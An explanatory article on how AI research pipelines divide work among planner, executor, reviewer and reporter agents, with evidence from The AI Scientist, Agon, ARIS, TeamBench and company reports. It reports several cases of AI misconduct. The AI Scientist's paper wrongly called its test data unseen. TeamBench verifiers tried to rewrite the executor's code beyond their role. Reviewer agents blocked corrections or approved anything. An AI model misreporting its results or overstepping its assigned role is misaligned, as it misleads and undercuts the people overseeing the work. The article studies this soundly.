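# Division of roles and accountability among AI agents that carry out research

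## What it means to run research with several AI agents

Automated research means giving the steps of a scientific project to a computer system: finding a question, reading the literature, running experiments, analysing the results and writing the paper. *The more you automate, the less you see*, an analysis of the pitfalls of such systems, traces this ambition back to earlier machines like the "Robot Scientist", which could identify functional genes in yeast metabolism by itself. Large language models, programs that produce text and computer code from text prompts, can take on many more of the steps, and since 2024 several groups have built systems that go from a broad topic to a finished manuscript. One of them, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours of continuous running, according to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

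In many of these systems, one model plans the project, another runs the experiments, another criticises the result and another writes it up, much as members of a laboratory might divide the work.

### The terms, on a small example

An invented project helps to define the terms. Ana manages email at a university and wants to know whether a new spam filter is better than the kind already in use. She has 10,000 messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and she gives the question to four AI agents.

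An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, carries it out, reads the result and chooses again. The agent that runs Ana's experiment writes a script, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the script. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that people use the word in many other ways. He recommends following Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang at the AI company Anthropic, who keep "agent" for models that direct their own process and use of tools. They call a system a "workflow" if it runs several models along a path that programmers fixed in advance.

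A *tool* is anything the model can use to act outside its own text, such as a search engine or a program that runs Python code. The model's *context* is the text available to it when it acts. If the planning agent rejected a dataset for a good reason but never wrote the reason down, that reason won't be in the context of the agent that runs the experiment, so that agent cannot take it into account.

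A *role* is a lasting assignment of one part of the work to an agent. Each role has its own instructions and often its own context, tools, model or authority. Ana's project has four roles.

- The planner searches the literature and picks the baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat. It settles on a filter from a well-known paper and writes a one-page plan: train both filters on 8,000 of the messages, test them on the other 2,000, and count the share that each sorts correctly.
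- The executor writes the code and runs it. The baseline sorts 91 percent of the test messages correctly and the new filter 94 percent. The executor saves the code, a log and a results file, and writes a two-page draft.
- The reviewer reads the draft, asks for a clearer description of the messages, and approves the draft once the executor has added one.
- The reporter turns the approved draft into a one-paragraph summary for Ana, which gives the two percentages and recommends the new filter.

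The ordered set of roles is called a *pipeline*. A role is different from a stage of the work, since a single agent can complete every stage alone, including a review of its own report, as the agents tested in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) do. A role's title also may not describe everything the agent does. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), the reviewer agent also assigns the tasks.

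The plan, the code, the log, the results file, the draft and the summary are *artifacts*, stored products of the work. Passing an artifact from one role to the next is a *handoff*. Some systems give the handoff a fixed form. For example, the writer agent in *BrainPilot* (2026), a system for brain science, drafts its reports from "handoff packets" that the specialist agents prepare. In Ana's project, the executor receives the plan but none of the papers that the planner read. The reviewer receives the draft but not the code or the results file, which stay in the executor's folder. Ana receives the summary, though she could also open the folder if she thought to.

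The system also needs an *orchestrator* to decide which role acts next and what that role receives. Ana's orchestrator is a short script that calls the four agents in order. An orchestrator can also be an agent, like the one in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) that plans the research and delegates searching and writing to two other agents.

### The AI Scientist, from idea to review

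The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners built The AI Scientist to automate the whole research process in machine learning, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes the system. One of its two versions starts from a code template that people supply. The other, introduced a year earlier in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), writes its own code from scratch and produced the papers discussed below.

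A person starts a run by supplying a broad topic. A language model proposes research ideas, searches the literature database Semantic Scholar for earlier work, and revises its proposals based on what it finds. It then produces a structured file with a title, hypothesis, abstract, note on related work, list of experiments and list of risks. In one such file, the model proposed adding a penalty term to the training of a neural network, in the hope of improving the network's compositional generalisation, its ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The file then goes to the experiment phase.

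There, an "experiment progress manager" takes the idea through four stages. It starts with a minimal working prototype, then tunes settings such as the learning rate, then carries out the main research agenda, and ends with ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. Each stage has a stopping rule. For instance, the first ends when a prototype runs, and the last two end when the computing budget runs out.

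Within each stage, the system tries many versions of the experiment and arranges them in a tree, where each attempt builds on an earlier one. For each attempt, a model writes a short plan and Python code, and the system runs the code for at most an hour. If the code crashes, the system marks the attempt as buggy and keeps the error message for a later repair. If the code works, it saves its measurements in data files, a second script plots them, and a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, critiques the plots. The system also marks the attempt as buggy if a plot has a flaw such as a missing legend or a misleading axis. It then extends several attempts in parallel, repairing some and refining others. At the end of the stage, a language model picks the best attempt, whose code becomes the starting point for the next stage. The manager also repeats the chosen experiment with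 different random seeds to show how much the result depends on chance.

The paper a system produces may not match the input it was given. The input file on the penalty term listed two standard test sets for compositional generalisation, one for translation and one for turning questions into formal queries. The finished paper tests the idea only on short arithmetic expressions that the system generated itself.

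The experiment phase produces three summaries, one each for the baseline, the main research and the ablations. They go first to a plotting step, where a model uses them and the locations of the data files to write one script that draws all the final figures. The programming blogger codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, found that the system removes the headline metrics from this model's input, so the script has to load the real numbers from disk and the model cannot retype them wrongly.

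The writing model then receives the idea, the three summaries, the plotting script, the figure file names and a vision-language model's descriptions of the figures. It also receives references that a separate loop collected in up to 20 rounds of searching. It drafts the whole paper in one pass, then revises it several times using a list of typesetting errors and the vision-language model's comments on whether the figures, captions and text agree.

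The finished PDF goes to the Automated Reviewer, which writes five independent reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Another model call then merges them, as a senior reviewer at a conference would. The merged review contains scores, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues found that these decisions matched human ones about as closely as human reviewers match one another. In the launch script that codepointer examined, review is the last step, so the review goes to the people who started the run and is never passed back to the writing model. Lu and colleagues used the scores mainly to compare versions of their system.

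### Its publication record

The team submitted three manuscripts to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on negative and unexpected results at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. The workshop's organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. The paper on the penalty term received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

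The team had arranged in advance to withdraw any successful paper, and did so. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would very likely have accepted the paper. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) adds that the organisers skipped the meta-review, where they could still have rejected it.

The team reviewed the three papers itself and concluded that none met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32 percent of submissions, compared with 70 percent at the workshop. Information scientist Jodi Schneider said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into such a workshop. The student might need a semester, though, while the system took up to 15 hours and cost about $140.

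People made choices along the way. Yamada and colleagues report that the system first generated about twenty ideas. The team then changed the instructions to favour practical applications and got about twenty more. They picked three ideas from the pool, ran each one several times, and submitted the best manuscript from each set of runs. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text. The team wanted to see whether the system could get at least one paper through review, so the acceptance of one paper in three doesn't show how often a typical run succeeds.

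Yamada and colleagues also read the code behind the successful paper. The manuscript describes the test set as expressions that the network had not seen during training, but they found an overlap of roughly 57 percent between the training and test sets. They reported this themselves and still considered the paper technically sound and a borderline case for acceptance at the workshop.

The record is also dated, since the code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and much of the criticism from GPT-4o, both 2024 models. The research agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) run on gpt-6.1-sol, with Claude Opus 5.5 as reviewer. Lu and colleagues found that newer models raised the scores their Automated Reviewer gave. Even so, Kong and colleagues, whose survey runs to June 2026, concluded that fully autonomous systems did not yet consistently meet the standard of major venues.

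### Planner, executor, reviewer, reporter

Ana's four roles fit The AI Scientist only roughly. The idea phase is closest to a planner because it lists the experiments, but planning continues after that phase. The model that writes the code for each attempt also writes the plan for that attempt, and the experiment manager decides when to move to the next stage. The executor is the code-writing model plus a Python interpreter, which is not an agent.

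Reviewing is harder to assign to one agent, because one model criticises the code after each run, another criticises the plots, and the Automated Reviewer judges the PDF. Published accounts also disagree on whether the system has a reviewer. Lu and colleagues count the Automated Reviewer as its final phase, while *The more you automate, the less you see* describes the first version of The AI Scientist as having a peer-review stage and the second as having none.

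Ana's reporter corresponds to the plotting, citation and writing steps in The AI Scientist. The AI Scientist's writing model also does some reviewing, because it revises its own draft. It writes before the review, while Ana's reporter writes after it.

codepointer found no central agent acting as orchestrator, only about a dozen function calls in a fixed order. In Schluntz and Zhang's terms, the outer system is a workflow, and most of the open-ended decisions are made within the experiment phase. Several roles also share one model. In the default settings of the published code, GPT-4o gathers the citations, reviews the paper and inspects the figures.

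### Three questions

Ana now has a paragraph in which the new filter beats the baseline by three percentage points. Suppose the planner chose a weak baseline that almost any recent filter would beat. The executor would run it as planned, and the figures of 91 and 94 percent would be accurate. Would the later roles correct the mistake, pass it on unchanged or make it worse?

The reviewer had a chance to object, but it read only the draft and may run on the same model as the planner and the executor. It is therefore unclear whether an AI reviewer in that position would notice what the author missed.

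Ana read one paragraph at the end of a process she did not watch. Could she have noticed the problem, understood it and stopped the work in time? If the university installs the new filter based on that paragraph, who is accountable for the decision?

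## What separates one role from another

Ana's four agents have different titles, but a title is only one part of a role. Two agents can differ in five ways.

- *Instructions* are the standing text that describes the agent's job, including a title such as "reviewer".
- *Context* depends on what each agent receives: the planner has the papers, the reviewer only the draft.
- *Tools* differ as well: the executor can run a script, while the reviewer can only read and write text.
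- The *underlying model* is the language model that produces the agent's output.
- *Authority* is the power to approve or block work. Ana's reporter receives a draft only after the reviewer has approved it.

Two agents with different titles may differ only in a few lines of instructions. Suppose a researcher ran a planner and a reviewer on the same model, in one continuous conversation, with the same tools, and wrote a script that continued regardless of what the reviewer said. The reviewer would already have the planner's reasons for choosing the baseline in its context, and it could not stop the draft.

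*Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea in SCION, a research system in which every agent runs on the same program. The paper defines a role as a profile with seven entries: an identifier, a kind, a scope, a set of tools, a set of skills, a memory and a policy for running. The profile governs what the agent can see, use, remember and write. For example, a reading agent receives evidence from the literature, while an execution agent receives the commands and files of one project. The profile has no entry for the underlying model, so the five-part definition adds one.

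### Published designs

The practice of giving language models job titles goes back to ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems from 2023 that write software by imitating a company. Their agents have titles such as product manager, programmer and tester, and each hands its documents or code to the next.

Some research systems divide work among specialist agents. *Build Your Personalized Research Group* (Li, Ren et al., 2025) describes two early examples. In Agent Laboratory, the agents work through three fixed stages: literature review, experimentation and report writing. Google's AI co-scientist runs its agents asynchronously, with computing resources allocated in advance.

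Li and colleagues built freephdlabor around a manager agent that chooses the next step after reading each result. Five specialists handle ideas, experiments, file organisation, writing and review. Only the manager keeps track of the whole project and of what every other agent can do. All the agents save their work in a shared folder and refer to files in their messages instead of retyping the data. Their instructions come from one template, with the same general rules and folder guidelines, and differ mainly in the list of tools and the job description. In a sample run, the reviewer gave a draft 5 out of 10. The manager could have delivered the draft anyway, but it ordered more experiments and a rewrite, which the reviewer scored at 7.

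*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) puts more weight on the reviewer. By default, the executor and reviewer come from different model families, such as Claude and GPT, though users can change this. The executor sends the reviewer file locations and the purpose of the review, but no summary of the work, because a summary would lead the reviewer to judge the executor's framing. One setting determines whether the reviewer can open only the manuscript, the result files as well, or the whole code repository. Another determines whether the reviewer starts each round afresh or remembers its earlier objections.

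*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system with no central planner. In its standard set-up, three analyst agents propose experiments and six experiment agents run them. The agents post proposals to a forum, criticise one another's proposals before any experiment runs, and form teams around promising directions. If a team stops making progress, the agents reopen the discussion and may regroup if the affected teams endorse the change.

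Agon has 18 roles, arranged in loops. Sun, Ren and colleagues (*AGON*, 2026) kept the number low because every role prompt and handoff rule takes work to write and maintain. They judge a design by its number of useful calls to agents, divided by the sum of its role prompts and a weighted count of its handoff rules. A loop improves this ratio because it calls the same role many times. By their count, ARIS has 79 roles and The AI Scientist-v2 has about 110. The figure for The AI Scientist-v2 counts prompts, whereas codepointer found about a dozen function calls, so these totals depend heavily on what counts as a role.

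| | freephdlabor | ARIS | Agon | AutoScientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | One template with a section for each job | More than 65 skill files | 18 role prompts | Analyst or experiment agent |
| Context | Own task and past actions; the manager follows the whole project | Reviewer starts afresh or keeps earlier rounds | Critic starts afresh; files carry the project's history | Own memory plus a record open to all |
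| Tools | Common file tools plus specialist ones | Reviewer's access is adjustable | Adjustable for each role | Same coding agent for all |
| Model | Not part of how the design defines an agent | Different families by default | Adjustable for each role; a second model checks key steps | Same for all |
| Authority | Manager decides what follows a review | Score and open issues decide, for up to four rounds | Reviewers pass proposals and experiments; a person can block anything | Peers criticise proposals; affected teams endorse regrouping |

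Authority is the hardest of the five to infer from a job title. In freephdlabor, the reviewer gives a score and the manager decides what to do with it. The writer faces a gate, a point that work may pass only if it meets a stated condition. The writer cannot finish until two tools have checked the PDF for length, figures and leftover placeholder text. In ARIS, the review loop ends when the rounds run out, or when the score passes a threshold (6 out of 10 by default) and no critical issue remains open. A separate audit is advisory, so the project continues even if the experiment code fails the audit, but a later stage cannot mark the affected claims as fully supported until the problem is resolved.

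Critics also differ in what they can compare the work with. In *AI-Researcher*, by Tang, Xia and colleagues, an advisor agent checks the code agent's program against a list of the basic concepts in the research idea. Other agents have already traced these concepts to formulas in papers and to existing code. Ana's reviewer has no such list, so it can tell whether the draft is clear, but not whether the executor built the filter that the planner meant.

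### How Agon's loops work

Each of Agon's main loops improves one artifact. One role produces the artifact, and a critic checks it against a standard. The critic runs in a fresh context and, where possible, on a different model. A separate literature loop reads roughly 400 to 2,000 papers for each topic and gives the other loops notes on earlier work.

The idea loop starts from a topic, often just a few paragraphs and a handful of papers. An idea-creator agent surveys the field and proposes candidates. For each candidate, a refiner writes a new version and a reviewer judges how likely the idea is to become a paper at a top venue and how much it would matter in the best case. A fixed table turns the two judgements into a score between 1 and 9. An idea with low likelihood and exceptional impact gets a 6, the same as one with high likelihood and medium impact. Sun and colleagues separated the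 two judgements because agent reviewers tend to discard risky ideas too early.

The reviewer's score serves mainly to set how many times an idea is revised. Refinement stops once the idea's version number is at least its score minus two, so an idea that keeps a score of 9 goes to version 7, and one that keeps a score of 4 stops at version 2. The loop ends when every active idea has reached its final version and the latest literature search no longer changes the assessment of novelty or feasibility.

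In the proposal loop, a refiner turns a selected idea into a proposal with a method, claims and a list of experiments. A reviewer then decides whether the proposal is ready. If it isn't, the system searches the literature again and the refiner writes another version. The loop ends when the reviewer approves the proposal or when it reaches its version limit, so a proposal can leave the loop without approval.

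The experiment loop has an inner and an outer part. In the inner loop, a scientist agent plans the runs and interprets the results, coder agents write the programs and run them on remote servers, and an auditor checks the plan, the code and whether the reported results are real. The auditor reports back to the scientist, which plans the next runs. When the scientist judges that the work is ready, it sends the work to an outside reviewer, which looks at the whole workspace. The experiment stage ends if the reviewer's verdict is "ready"; otherwise, the system does another literature search and more rounds of the inner loop. According to Sun and colleagues, a well-designed project often takes dozens of versions in the outer loop and hundreds of rounds in the inner loop.

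The paper loop begins with a writer, an agent that draws figures, several auditors and a reviewer, who together produce a draft that compiles. A second stage then improves it:

1. The writer revises the manuscript, auditors inspect it, and the writer fixes every problem they raise.
2. A normal reviewer evaluates the paper, and the writer responds.
3. A "killer reviewer" builds the strongest case for rejection.
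4. Another agent, in the position of a conference's area chair, decides which of those attacks the paper fails to answer.
5. The writer fixes the remaining weaknesses, and the cycle starts again.

Auditors are used because the writing became strange when there were only reviewers. One draft earned high scores from reviewers running on models from several companies, even though its abstract opened with "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted". The auditors are meant to bring the text back to something a scientist might have written. Sun and colleagues give no condition for ending this second stage.

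### The argument for dividing the work

The case for separate roles rests on four premises:

1. An agent works better when its context holds less irrelevant material.
2. Different models suit different parts of the work.
3. Several agents can work at the same time.
4. A critic sees more if it starts afresh.

These are independent of one another, and they call for different things.

Reducing the context load requires only separate contexts, so the agents could all run on the same model with the same tools. Li and colleagues point out that a coding agent doesn't need to carry the material for the manuscript. Zheng, Wang and colleagues add that abandoned attempts, error messages and old discussions pile up in a long project until neither the scientist nor the agent can easily tell the main work from the clutter. SCION's coordinator therefore keeps only the objective, the key decisions, the branches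 of the project and approved summaries, while the specialists hold the rest. The drawback is that each specialist sees only part of the project.

Roles can match models to tasks only if the agents use different models. An agent titled "statistician" has the same knowledge of statistics as other agents that use the same model. Different tools can give it abilities that the others lack, but a single agent could have those tools too, so this is a reason to provide tools rather than to divide roles.

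Agents that work in parallel need separate contexts but can otherwise be identical. Agon gives each project one scientist, one auditor and a pool of coders that all have the same job. In AutoScientists, using two graphics processors shortened the time per experiment by a factor of 1.52, and using four shortened it by a factor of 2.18. Gao and colleagues say the speedup was less than proportional because extra processors don't reduce the time the language model spends reasoning.

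A critic can assess work afresh only if its context leaves out the author's reasoning. Using a different model may also help, if models from one family tend to make the same mistakes. For its criticism to have any effect, the critic also needs the authority either to hold the work back or to make another agent answer its objections. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer does not affect the paper it reviews, because it reads the paper after the last revision.

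None of the four premises depends on the agent's title. An agent has to know its task, but an instruction such as "check these figures against the results file" describes the task without calling the agent a reviewer.

### Does the title alone change the result?

Giving a model a persona does not seem to make it more accurate on factual questions. Zheng, Pei and Logeswaran (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, gave models from four families 2,410 questions, with and without a persona in the instructions, and found that personas did not improve accuracy. Choosing the best persona for each question after the fact would have helped considerably, but strategies for choosing it in advance often did no better than chance.

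In *MasHost Builds It All* (2025), groups of agents with roles unrelated to the question still answered mathematics and programming problems well. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that drew ten personas at a time from a library of twenty. Neither the choice of personas nor their diversity detectably affected the group's performance. The paper suggests that having distinct personas may still help agents differentiate themselves, whichever personas are used.

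These studies concern personas more than working instructions, and a planner's prompt usually does more than give the agent a name. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested the full instructions on teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all using the same model, with competition mathematics and college science problems. They then replaced the three sets of instructions with a single text, which told each agent that it was one of three working on the problem and should continue. They kept the order of the agents, the limit on calls and the grading the same.

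The role instructions changed how the agents behaved. On the mathematics problems, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12 percent of first rounds with roles, and in at least 85 percent without them. The team without roles was in effect three agents solving each problem in turn. Its first submitted answers were still as accurate as those of the team with roles for two of the models, and about five percentage points more accurate for the third.

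Teams with and without roles differed after a wrong first answer, largely because of the third agent's authority to block submissions. That agent had to approve an answer before the team could submit it to an evaluator, which had the solution and returned a hint after each failure. Agents with the reviewer's instructions often withheld approval. With gemma-4 on the mathematics problems, teams with roles corrected 22 percent of their wrong first answers, compared with 61 percent for teams without roles. In a follow-up on 400 problems, Yang, Thakur and colleagues kept the role instructions word for word but submitted the answer in every round, whether or not the reviewer approved. The share of wrong answers corrected rose from 20 to 61 percent.

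That follow-up was a single exploratory run with one model, and its design favoured frequent submission because each attempt brought reliable feedback. A research project rarely has an evaluator that knows the answer, and if Ana's reviewer holds back a bad draft, it may spare her a wrong recommendation. The method does carry over, though, because finding out what a role contributes requires varying its authority separately from its instructions.

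*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used software tasks to compare roles set by prompts alone, where the agents shared tools and message history, with roles enforced by separate containers and file permissions. Across 400 valid runs, the share of tasks that passed did not differ significantly. But the verifier tried to edit the executor's code 256 times with prompts alone, compared with 72 times under enforcement, so a checker that appears independent may really be a second author. Roles still overlapped under enforcement, where executors did more of their own planning, with 416 recorded instances compared with 261 under prompts alone.

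Strict boundaries between roles can also keep agents from finishing a task. Yang, Thakur and colleagues tested a version where the planner's output format had no field for an answer. The planner stopped giving answers, but between 8 and 17 percent of runs never finished because the agents kept breaking the required format.

A role seems to matter more when it comes with access that other roles lack. In TeamBench, only the planner and the verifier can read the full requirements, and only the executor can edit the code. Adding the planner raised the average partial score by 2.4 points in the main comparison, mostly on hard tasks with rules that the executor could not infer. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyzes TeamBench runs with six models on 28 tasks and reports that removing the planner lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 points. Differences in access to tools can have a similar effect. In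 a planning task in *Agents that Matter* (2026), the two worker agents with access to every available action received most of the credit among the workers.

The evidence on verifiers conflicts. Removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points in the reanalysis, but raised the average partial score by 5.5 points in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, which used a single model on 155 tasks. The two results come from different measures and tasks. TeamBench's default grading also requires a sign-off that a team without a verifier cannot give, which may account for part of the drop in pass rate.

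The closest evidence for research itself comes from AutoScientists. Gao and colleagues removed the three analyst agents and gave their duties to the experiment agents, keeping the same model and experimental budget. Results got worse on all four tasks tested. On one task, predicting whether a drug blocks a heart-related protein, the system fell from the 86th percentile of a public leaderboard to the 14th. The change also reduced the number of agents from nine to six, so the decline could come from having fewer agents as well as from losing the analyst role.

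### Assigning different models to different roles

The choice of model for each role can matter a great deal. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tried every pairing of four models as planner and executor on five sets of tasks. They compared each mixed team's score with what the same money would buy from the two single-model teams. For example, if a team using only model A scores 40 percent at $1 per task and a team using only model B scores 60 percent at $3, a mixed team that costs $2 per task has to beat 50 percent.

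On a set of software repairs, a team with GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor beat this standard by 44 percentage points. When the two models swapped roles, the team fell 8 points short. A team with Claude Opus 4.6 as planner and GLM-5.1 as executor fell 36 points short. On questions about financial documents, where all four models had similar scores, mixing models made almost no difference.

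To find out which role was holding a team back, Jiang and colleagues replaced a small model with a larger one from the same family, one role at a time. On the financial questions, a team with the small model in both roles scored 28.7 percent. A larger planner lowered the score to 20.0, a larger executor raised it to 60.0, and a team with both scored 57.3. Averaged over the two possible orders of upgrading, the larger executor added 34.3 points and the larger planner subtracted 5.7. On a set of clinical tasks, upgrading the planner added 29 points, while upgrading the executor added only 3. Paying for a stronger model can therefore bring little or no improvement if it is used in the wrong role.

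Jiang and colleagues also added a verifier that checked the plan before the executor acted on it. On a test of open-ended tool use, teams with one model in all three roles scored between 69 and 72 percent. The best team, with GLM-5.1 as planner, GPT-5.4 as verifier and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor, scored 83.8 percent. When GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 swapped roles, the score fell to 75.3 percent. GPT-5.4 was the better planner of the two, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only if it could have written a better plan itself.

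In TeamBench, Kim and colleagues found smaller effects when they tested all 27 ways of assigning models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to three roles. The choice of planner made no clear difference, and the Anthropic executor had an advantage of about 3 points. A team with a Google planner and Anthropic models in the other two roles passed 26.7 percent of tasks, while an all-Anthropic team passed 22.7 percent and cost nearly twice as much. However, the ranking of the 27 teams changed so much between repeated runs that a four-point gap is weak evidence of which team is best.

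## When several agents do better than one

Ana could have given her whole question to one agent. It would have read the papers, run both filters and written the summary in a single context, probably for less money. Most of the experiments described so far compare one team with another, so she can't learn from them whether she needed a team.

In June 2025, two companies that build agents gave opposite answers on whether several agents do better than one. Both have since revised their advice, and a large experiment has compared teams with single agents on six kinds of task.

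### Anthropic's case for a team

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the company's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and the user's own files. A lead agent splits the question and starts several subagents. The subagents search at the same time, each in its own context, and send condensed findings to the lead agent, which puts together the answer.

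The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* gives the example of a request for every board member of the 65 information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent has to search one company after another, and the results overflow its context before it finishes. Subagents can take a few companies each, because who sits on one board doesn't affect the search for another.

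In Anthropic's internal tests, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent, according to a summary by ZenML. Willison, who had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the trouble, wrote that Anthropic's account had changed his mind.

The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and companies charge by the token. ZenML also reports that token use explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens.

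Anthropic made a case for teams of agents but considered them a poor fit for work where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and it included most coding tasks in that category.

### Cognition's case for one agent

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents" in the same month. Cognition makes Devin, an agent that writes software. *Cognition / Devin* summarises the two principles behind Yan's argument. First, agents should share their full traces, the complete record of what each one read and did, because a short message leaves out the decisions behind it. Second, every action involves unwritten decisions, and a system becomes fragile when several agents make them separately.

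Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* retells Yan's example of two subagents building a copy of the phone game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. The first might draw scenery in the style of Super Mario, while the second makes a bird that doesn't match it and moves the wrong way. A third agent then has to combine the two. Giving both subagents the original request would help, but they could still choose clashing styles because neither sees what the other is doing. Yan therefore recommended a single agent that works through the task in order.

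jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a later session with Yan, compares a team of agents to a game of telephone. It leaves room for subagents that only read, for example to search the code and report what they find.

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, noticed that both posts are largely about getting the right context to each agent. Their advice differs mainly because the tasks do. A lead agent can put two search results side by side even if the subagents worked in different ways, but two halves of a program have to run together, so an unstated difference in how two agents wrote them can break the program.

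### How the advice has changed

Yan returned to the subject on 22 April 2026 with "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". In announcing it, Cognition (2026) said that the landscape had changed. Cognition says that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes at a time.

The clearest example is a review loop, in which one agent writes a set of code changes and another looks for bugs in it. The reviewer finds two bugs per set on average, and 58 percent of them are severe, according to ZenML's summary of the article. Cognition also runs manager agents that direct other agents through tasks lasting a week. Several of these agents edit code, but Cognition suggests splitting such work into independent batches, with a separate copy of Devin for each, so that every batch still follows the rule of having one writer. Cognition says communication and delegation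 between agents are among the problems still unsolved, and that models need better training for both.

Anthropic has become more cautious. In January 2026, Cara Phillips and colleagues there published a guide, much of which covers when not to use several agents, as gu-log (2026) points out. *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77* (2026), a Korean review of the company's blog, quotes the guide's observation that some teams spent months on elaborate designs, then found that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. Phillips and colleagues estimate that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. According to Blockchain News, this is because agents load the same context several times, send each other messages and summarise their results for every handoff.

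The most important advice for research pipelines, from Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), is to divide work by the context each agent needs instead of by type of work. Splitting a project among a planner, an executor and a reporter divides it by type of work. In Ana's project, the executor needs to know why the planner chose its baseline, so by this rule one agent should do both jobs. A separate reviewer is easier to justify if it has explicit criteria. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives.

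Stronger models may also benefit less from subagents. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, by only 2.8 percent over the best single-agent runs. In October 2026, Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality and lower cost if the main agent can load instructions and tools as it needs them.

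Yet Anthropic has also run some of the largest teams. In 2026, a team of Claude agents produced the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents used Prove2Me, a platform that stores a proof as a tree of smaller statements. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, the work took 11 days and required 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says the agents used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. In November, the company reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof with general tools and a shared database.

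This task was unusually easy to divide. Once a statement is fixed, an agent can rely on it without knowing how another agent will prove it. The proof language, Lean, then checks every step and rejects any invalid proof.

### An experiment on six kinds of task

The cases above come mostly from companies describing their own products. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents more systematically. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested one single-agent design and four team designs:

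- In the independent design, three agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents, checks what they return and can order further rounds.
- In the decentralised design, three agents debate with one another for three rounds.
- The hybrid design has an orchestrator, but the agents can also exchange messages directly.

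They ran these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, and with eight of the models on two more sets, for a total of 260 configurations. The prompts and tools stayed the same across designs. The table shows average scores for five of the six sets, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Independent team |
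|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised (+80.8%) | (+57%) |
| Web search | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised (+9.2%) | (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised (+5.6%) | (−11%) |
| Software repair, SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid (−2.1%) | 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid (−39.1%) | 17.0% (−70.0%) |

On the sixth set, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored 34.4 percent. The independent team did slightly better (+1.7 percent) and the centralised team much worse (−19.2 percent). Averaged over all the team results, the change was −0.3 percent.

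The logs show why the results for finance and planning differed so much. When a centralised team researched a merger, one agent read regulatory news, a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to search these sources in turn and covered each thinly.

In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to make an object from materials it already has. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. But looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do.

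#### Was the compute equal?

Kim, Gu and colleagues state that all the designs had the same budget, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three debating agents could each take three steps in each of three rounds, or 27 in total. They also calculate that the single agent achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token as the centralised team. Since the two had almost the same overall success rate (46.6 and 46.3 percent), the team must have used about three times as many tokens.

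If the teams did spend more, the comparison favoured them, so their losses on software and planning would be stronger evidence against using teams, and their gain on finance would be weaker evidence for it.

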